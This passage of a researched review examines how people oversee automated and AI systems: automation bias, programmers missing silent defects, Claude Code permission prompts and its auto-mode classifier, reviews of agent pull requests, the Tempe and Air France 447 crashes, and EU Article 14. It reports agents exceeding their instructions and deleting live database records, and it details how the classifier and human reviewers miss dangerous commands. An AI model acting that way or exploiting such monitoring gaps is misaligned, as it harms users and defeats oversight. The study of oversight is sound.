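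Accuracy did not fall between the first and second halves of the 32 applications. But reviewing them took only about 11 to 16 minutes, at 20 to 30 seconds each, so this is weak evidence about whether accuracy would fall for a recruiter who reads applications all day.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

The recruiters' shorter reading times suggest that some of them were not looking closely at the applications. A person can also examine an output without checking the part that is wrong, or check it without understanding what the check reveals. Others may defer to the machine, accepting its answer despite seeing evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias.

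In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked, using the standard categories. A supposed AI suggested a category for each. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

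| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Fading attention does not explain these results well. Right and wrong suggestions appeared in the same set of 40, so tired radiologists should have done worse on both. Wrong suggestions were also common, at 30% of the set, and the radiologists had to rate every case, so they could not miss one the way Mackworth's volunteers missed a jump of the pointer. They also cannot simply have copied the suggestions, because they were wrong in about a fifth of the cases where the AI was right. Most probably, they looked at the images and let the suggestions sway them.

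Automation bias can produce false alarms as well as misses. When the AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists followed the suggestion more than experienced ones did. In a clinic, this could lead to needless further tests for healthy women.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI in this experiment was simulated and erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the ratings. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists can be swayed, but not how often this happens at work. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. People may therefore defer to a trusted colleague much as they do to an AI.

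Experience seems to have protected radiologists better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marked harmless features as aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers judged those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Thirty readings per group is a small sample for concluding that experts are immune, especially since the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study were not.

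When an AI misses something, the person checking its output has no suggestion to disagree with. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers typically caught 71% when working alone and 39% when working with the AI. Their eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong, so at least part of the problem may have been where they looked. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, but the readers' situation closely resembles that of a radiologist checking a fluent draft report that omits one finding.

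*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports why radiologists in training revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They changed the category about equally often because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, because they trusted it more than their own first judgement, or for other or unclear reasons. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. A hospital therefore could not tell from the number of revisions alone whether the AI had made its radiologists more careful or more compliant.

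Knowing AI's weaknesses does not necessarily prevent such errors. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Half the physicians received advice with serious errors in three cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

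People who sometimes defer to a wrong AI may still do better with it than without it, if it is right often enough. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, also described by Sánchez, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, in which two readers assess every mammogram. AI support reduced screen-reading work by 44%, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were about as common with it (1.55 per 1,000) as without it (1.76). The trial compared whole arrangements, so it did not measure how many of the AI's own mistakes the radiologists caught. Its results still show that automation bias in an experiment is weak evidence against using AI, because the experiment measures only the harm from the AI's errors.

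### Programmers checking an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded what people do while they check a coding agent, which helps to distinguish checking poorly from not checking. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some said they deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work, and one called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others did not notice they had stopped checking until something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

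In the main experiment, 36 people who could program in Python used an agent to complete six short tasks. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code. In another two its code failed an automatic check, which came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two the code passed the check but had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants had to pass the check before handing in their work, but they were told in the instructions that it covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

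Visible failures were easy to notice, but participants repaired only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The repair rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. The table shows how each of the 71 attempts ended.

| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that was not the defect | 5 |
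| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |
| Repaired the defect | 28 |

In 33 of the 43 failed attempts, participants did extra checking, but it was too general or aimed at the wrong risk, or they misread the results. General checking included running the supplied example again and asking the agent to check its own code. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this error. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, the participant had to work out how the program could go wrong, which takes much of the understanding needed to write the program.

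Self-described beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the repair rate.

Participants seldom knew they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high after failures as after successes, and it barely changed after participants saw their results for the first three tasks. An employer who asked checkers to refer only work they felt unsure about for further review would therefore receive few of these defects.

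Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and ten of them said they had been more thorough on the one they caught. Successful attempts also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones, although some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code. Participants spent a larger share of their time not typing during successful attempts, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that treated pauses as inattention could therefore have flagged the better checkers.

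A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six participants contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before (39%) and after (40%) a visible failure.

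Participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second. They did extra checking about as often in both rounds, but in the second they more often recognised what they had found. By then they had seen their earlier results, and one participant said that learning of a failure had made him or her suspect "a trap in the questions". Physical arousal, measured with a watch, fell gradually over the session. Lower arousal therefore did not necessarily mean worse checking, at least in a session that also taught people that the agent made hidden mistakes.

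### Rare errors and long sessions

Few experiments, if any, vary an AI's error rate across a realistic range or follow the same checker for hours. Dell'Acqua came closest to varying the error rate, with AIs that were wrong 25%, 15% or 0% of the time. In the mammogram experiment the AI was wrong on 30% of the main set, and a third of the programmers' tasks contained a silent defect. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how AI affects radiologists when cancer is unusually common (half of the mammograms showed it), which differs from making the AI's mistakes rare.

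Realistic experiments would require many hours from each participant or a large number of participants. If an AI errs once in 1,000 outputs, a participant has to check about 10,000 outputs to encounter ten errors, which takes about 56 hours at 20 seconds per output. Researchers could instead give each participant a single error late in a session, as Molloy and Parasuraman did with automation in 1996, but they would need a large sample to estimate the detection rate precisely.

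Until someone does this, the best evidence on rare errors comes from the experiments on visual search and automated machines. They suggest that people would catch a smaller share of errors from a very reliable AI than they did in the experiments with AI output. The effect of long hours is harder to predict. The recruiters' accuracy held steady and the programmers improved, but both sessions were short, and the programmers received feedback that a worker might never get.

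### Motivation, boredom and satisfaction

Most experiments on how people feel about working with AI ask them to write something, with no planted errors to find. A study by Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues (2025) included four experiments with about 3,500 participants. According to Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, the tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a performance review. Some people used ChatGPT for the first task and did a second alone, while others did both without AI. Those who had used ChatGPT reported 11% less intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) and 20% more boredom.

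These figures describe the second task, which everyone did without AI. An article by the researchers, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, likewise says that people became bored when they moved on to work without AI. The researchers attribute this to people feeling less in charge of the AI-assisted task and so less connected to it. People might also simply be disappointed to return to slower, unaided work after an easy task. Either way, the study is poor evidence that checking AI is itself boring. It is more relevant to jobs that alternate between work with and without AI, such as radiology if only some scans come with a drafted report.

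Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, studied work closer to the checker's role. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone and a second one with ChatGPT 3.5 the next day. For the second story, one group could only prompt the AI and accept or reject what it produced. Another group supplied the idea and outline and left the drafting to the AI. A third group worked with the AI throughout.

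Students who could only approve or reject were less satisfied than the other two groups. Their average rating of the process's flexibility fell from 5.10 to 4.31 out of 7 between the first and second days. They also expressed less pride in their stories, and one felt "super removed from the content". Their stories received lower ratings than those of students who worked with the AI throughout, and the narrower role saved no more time.

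The evidence on satisfaction is weaker than these comparisons make it seem. When Hosanagar and Ahn compared how much each group's satisfaction had changed from its starting point, the differences could have been due to chance. They had also barred the approving group from contributing ideas, which must be especially frustrating in creative writing. Hosanagar and Ahn suggest that a confirming role might suit routine tasks that already give people little satisfaction. A radiologist might mind approving draft reports on normal chest X-rays much less than a novelist would mind approving chapters.

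People can also enjoy a job in which an AI decides what they do. In a 2023 experiment with 196 participants, Hemmer and five co-authors had an AI delegate some cases to people. Participants performed better and were more satisfied, whether or not they knew that the AI had chosen their cases. The researchers attribute this to self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do the task well. Participants solved their cases themselves, so the result does not show that people enjoy watching an AI solve the rest. It does suggest that dissatisfaction comes less from having an AI in charge than from having no real work to do.

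People who are more satisfied with AI also do not necessarily produce better work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants who began the session more comfortable delegating to AI ended it more engaged, more satisfied and much more confident in the output, but their output was no more complete or valid than that of other participants. One sceptical designer, who lacked the expertise to judge the AI's work, was uneasy about relying on it at all. These are correlations among a few people, and the study did not test whether contented participants missed more errors. Still, a firm would learn little about how many errors its checkers catch by asking whether they are happy and confident.

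## Records from AI tools in daily use

Experiments on checking AI rarely last more than an hour or two, but people who use the coding agent Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, records what these users approve, refuse and interrupt. Public code repositories record who commented on a change before it became part of a program. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment, and the people in them were doing their own work, but they seldom show which decisions were mistakes.

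### The permission prompt

Some commands a coding agent runs can do harm that never appears in the finished code, such as deleting data or sending a password to an outside server. Until August 2026, before Claude Code ran a command or changed a file, it by default showed the user what it was about to do and waited for them to approve or refuse. This permission prompt is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

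In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the newer users may have had simpler tasks.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, but only 3% of its commands. Anthropic treats this contrast as a sign that people approve commands by reflex. The contrast does show that users are willing to refuse, but people have more opinions about plans. A developer may reject a plan to ask for a different feature, and have no view on which command the agent uses to search a folder. In about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic estimated that users made 70% of the decisions about what to do and only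 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each user message set off about ten actions by the agent.

Many users have also reduced the number of permission prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. The 97% approval rate leaves out those sessions, which probably include many of the least closely watched.

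In surveys, users describe their attention as selective. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests, allowing several answers. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. Someone who really works this way could approve nearly everything at a glance and still stop the dangerous commands.

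Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of that half, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be chance. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without a close look than others did, for six of the seven kinds of action. Developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed reported less of it for several risky kinds, including destructive commands and access to passwords.

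### What an approval rate can show

A careful reviewer would also approve nearly every command if nearly every command were safe. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of almost a million sampled actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The sample came from agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models.

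In an invented example, three reviewers each see 10,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. Each also refuses 290 safe commands for ordinary reasons, such as the agent working in the wrong folder.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused, of 10 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every danger | 10 | 97.00% |
| Catches half | 5 | 97.05% |
| Catches none | 0 | 97.10% |

The approval rates of the perfect reviewer and the useless one differ by a tenth of a percentage point, the share of commands that are dangerous. Someone who saw only the approval rate could not tell the two reviewers apart. To measure misses, someone has to know which commands were dangerous.

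### People and a classifier on the same dangerous commands

Anthropic created such cases for a test that it published in August 2026, when it announced that Claude Code would stop asking for permission by default. In the new default, auto mode, an AI model called a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve something.

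A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text and as developers in a chart caption. They worked in an environment built for the study, on projects that were not their own. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being tested. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

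The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
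| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a tester's refusal or a block by the classifier had been enough to stop a command, 943 commands (89.6%) would have been stopped, about half a percentage point more than with the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they were weakest where a second check would have been most useful.

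Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Laboratory studies of vigilance also find that performance declines over time, although these testers did poorly from the start. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose at random when the command would appear. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest or whose tasks produced many harmless requests.

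Anthropic also did not publish how often the testers refused safe commands, so their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, is unknown. If they refused 3% of safe commands, roughly the refusal rate in ordinary use, a detection rate of 13.6% would give a d′ of about 0.8, which is weak sensitivity. If they refused 0.1%, d′ would be about 2.0, and most of the misses would come from a very strict threshold for refusing. Weak sensitivity calls for clearer prompts or more knowledgeable reviewers, while an overly strict threshold calls for a stronger reason to refuse.

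The testers may also have been less careful than working developers, because they had no data of their own to lose and may have assumed that a test environment was harmless. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were supposed to be obviously dangerous. The test is strong evidence that people who click through a series of prompts can miss an obvious danger, but weaker evidence that developers at work miss 86% of dangers.

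### How far the result carries

People did much better in an experiment outside Anthropic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who approved or refused each action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones.

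Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Of the actions Yan's participants saw, 39% were excessive, the descriptions were in plain language, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. The actions were also milder, so some approvals were a matter of preference. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task did not require but few people would mind. Without that action, those who reviewed everything would have blocked about 68%.

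In a second group, a model handled the actions it judged safe and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven excessive ones. This cut the number of prompts by almost half and raised the share that were excessive from 39% to 70%. Research on rare targets would suggest a higher detection rate at that share, but participants blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, slightly fewer than those who reviewed everything. The difference is small enough to be chance, and some participants may also have assumed that the model had already removed anything objectionable. This matters for auto mode, which returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The person then sees fewer prompts and a larger share of them deserve a refusal, but Yan's results don't suggest that this alone makes people stricter.

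Auto mode did worse on real incidents than on the planted commands. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions during employees' work, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and it still recommends manual review there.

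Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts on Anthropic's product site, an engineer at the payroll software company Gusto says he switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because the work in them is riskier.

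Anthropic has a commercial interest in these comparisons because it sells the automated alternative, and Vorwerck promotes auto mode partly on the ground that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. Outside firms have tested the classifier. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, attacked it with synthetic cases, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. But the comparison with people rests on Anthropic's account of its vendor's study. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that it can resist malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

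### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Anthropic also measured how often users interrupted a turn, which is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%.

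Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, people now watch the AI work instead of approving each action, which means fewer tedious prompts but worse consequences when their attention lapses.

Other explanations are possible, and Anthropic mentions several. Beginners can refuse a bad step at the approval prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that require more guidance. The original default settings also pushed newcomers towards approving each step individually, whatever they preferred. People who reach 750 sessions may have been unusually active supervisors from the start.

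The number of interruptions is as hard to interpret as the approval rate. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and users had received enough help to continue alone in 7%. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

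In independent logs, users objected more often after the agent had finished than while it was working. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, but they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46%. They objected after turns about as often when the agent wrote practically all the code. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic had reported, so users could not rely on it to tell them when it needed help.

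Faults still got into the code despite frequent objections. An automatic scanner flagged 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in sessions where agents wrote at least 99% of the code, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all of it. The projects may have differed, and not every scanner warning is a real weakness. But the pattern resembles the results of Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, in which programmers readily noticed visible failures but missed most silent defects.

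### Who reviews code written by AI

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, so that others can comment before someone accepts it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review. Of those with a review, 59% had reviews only from other AI tools.

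The same projects reviewed people's work about as often. In repositories that received both kinds of pull request, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the people's had no review. At least one person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's (calculated from Duma and colleagues' counts). The human reviewers' comments differed more. Instructions to an AI tool, for instance to fix an error, made up 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests, compared with 2% on people's. The remaining comments included detailed criticism but also brief approvals and thanks, so a recorded human review may have involved little checking.

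In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found a much wider gap when they counted comments and reviews by people other than the submitter. Among accepted pull requests that people made with AI, 79% had no such comments or reviews, compared with about 20% of those that people made alone. But when an agent submitted the work under its own account, fewer than 2% had none.

Gao and colleagues' counting method may explain part of this contrast. If a developer directs an agent but submits the result themselves, they count as the submitter, and any checking they did is not recorded. If the agent submits the same work, the developer's comments count as outside feedback. Gao and colleagues also suspect that people use AI mainly for easy changes that need less review, though they did not analyse the tasks.

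## Accidents, blame and the legal duty to watch

Code repositories record who reviewed a change, but rarely whether a missed fault hurt anyone. Accident investigators start from the harm and work backwards to what the person on watch was doing. Their reports describe individual failures of supervision in far more detail than any usage record. Courts and legislators must then decide how much blame belongs to the watcher.

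### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and the system, and to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

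The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier positions each time. Uber's engineers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, the software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact.

The engineers had built in a one-second delay before any hard braking, so that the car would not react to false alarms and the operator could take control. After that second, the braking they permitted could no longer prevent the collision, and they had set the system not to brake hard just to reduce the impact. The car sounded an alert and hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars were likely to interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash,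 its system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

With those protections gone, only Vasquez could have prevented the crash. A camera inside the car showed that she was looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. An account of hers streamed a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash, and it named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

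The investigators also listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then simplified note-taking with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Supervisors could have used the cameras to check whether operators were paying attention, but they rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, such reviews caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in late 2017.

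Nine months after the crash, Uber resumed testing with two people in each car. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two hours. The old limit had been ten hours of driving. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

### What the investigators inferred

The recordings show where Vasquez was looking and for how long. The NTSB went further and called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", citing laboratory research that included the 1993 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. The explanation is plausible because Vasquez had good reason to expect another uneventful lap. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times in all.

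But fading attention during the drive cannot explain what she did, because she set up the phone beforehand and the show was already streaming when the car reached the public road. Her longest look away, 26.5 seconds, came on the first lap. The NTSB also ruled out fatigue. If monotony or trust led her to the phone, it was because of what she had learned on earlier shifts, and investigators had no record of how her behaviour changed over those months.

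The driver could still respond to an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The successful drone operators who glanced back at intervals had relied on similar prompts. When Herzberg approached, the system gave no alert until it was too late for the driver to act on it.

The source of the distraction is disputed. Vasquez told investigators that she had been looking at the tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that she had been reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If they were right, a competing work task drew her eyes from the road, as in the laboratory studies of complacency, and boredom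 may have had little to do with it.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had left the cockpit shortly before, so two copilots had to take over. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), French investigators found that "inappropriate control inputs" then destabilised the aircraft. The crew pushed it into a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and never recovered.

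The copilots knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, so the chime that Uber later installed would not have helped them. They could not control the aircraft by hand, at night and in a storm, with speed readings they could not trust. Closer attention to the instruments during the quiet hours beforehand would not have prevented the ice, and might not have helped them afterwards.

Bainbridge's warning about lost skill fits this accident better than her warning about lost attention, but not perfectly. Prosecutors accused the companies of training pilots poorly and of failing to act on earlier sensor faults. If pilots never learned to handle a failure at high altitude, they didn't lose that skill through years of monitoring, and the remedy is to teach it rather than to give them more routine flying by hand.

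### The missing successes

An accident investigation begins only after a watcher has failed or had no chance to succeed. Its files cover only the dangerous errors that operators did not catch, so they cannot show whether operators catch 99 out of 100 or one in ten.

The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash does not include how often operators took over and no crash followed, which is the important figure for estimating their success rate. It does include 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars while they were driving themselves, between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car. In another, the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car. Vasquez and other operators said that they regularly met people crossing outside crosswalks, which the software could not anticipate, so operators may have prevented collisions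 like the one in Tempe.

Accidents are better evidence of how a safeguard can fail than of how often it does. The Tempe crash shows that one person's inattention could defeat the safeguard, because Uber had removed the second operator and the automatic braking that might have compensated. We can't conclude from it that most operators were inattentive.

### The person who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that people who supervise automated systems often absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator. Her main examples include Air France 447 and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island.

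The prosecution after the Tempe crash resembles her account. In March 2019, a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and asked the police to investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Vasquez's lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only", according to NHPR.

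Vasquez had more control than Elish's argument assumes, though. She could have stopped the car if she had been looking, and watching a television show at the wheel would be a serious lapse in any job. The prosecutors' decision did not address the choices that made her lapse fatal. The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, gave those choices far more attention. Uber also faced consequences, since it settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme.

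After Air France 447 crashed, accident investigators concentrated on the pilots, and a lower French court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023. But on 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of corporate manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reported. Daniele Lamy, who leads the victims' association and lost her son in the crash, said the verdict had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

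Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, equal to a few minutes' revenue, and both said they would appeal. Airbus (2026) pointed out that investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019. Blame therefore does not always stay with the operator, but shifting it in this case took 17 years and a second trial, and the verdict may be overturned on appeal.

The writer Cory Doctorow made a stronger claim in a December 2025 lecture, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*. He called a person assisted by a machine a centaur, and a person who has to serve the machine at its own pace a "reverse centaur". In one of his examples, a hospital dismisses most of its radiologists and keeps a few to approve an AI's diagnoses faster than anyone could check them. The radiologist who signed is at fault if the AI misses a tumour, and Doctorow argues that taking this blame is the real purpose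 of the job.

Elish describes blame that may fall on the operator unintentionally, whereas Doctorow says employers want someone to blame. Neither the Tempe crash nor Air France 447 is evidence of such a motive. Uber combined two jobs to run more cars, and its managers seem to have neglected the risk rather than arranged for somebody to take the blame. Having fewer radiologists also need not mean worse care. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists supported by AI had less reading to do and found more cancers. Doctorow's description fits best where an employer requires workers to sign off on the AI's output but sets a pace too fast for them to check it properly.

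### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act turns oversight into a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or public bodies use to assess claims for benefits. Article 14 is addressed mainly to providers, the companies that develop these systems. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The people assigned to the task must be able to:

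- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to give the oversight role to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

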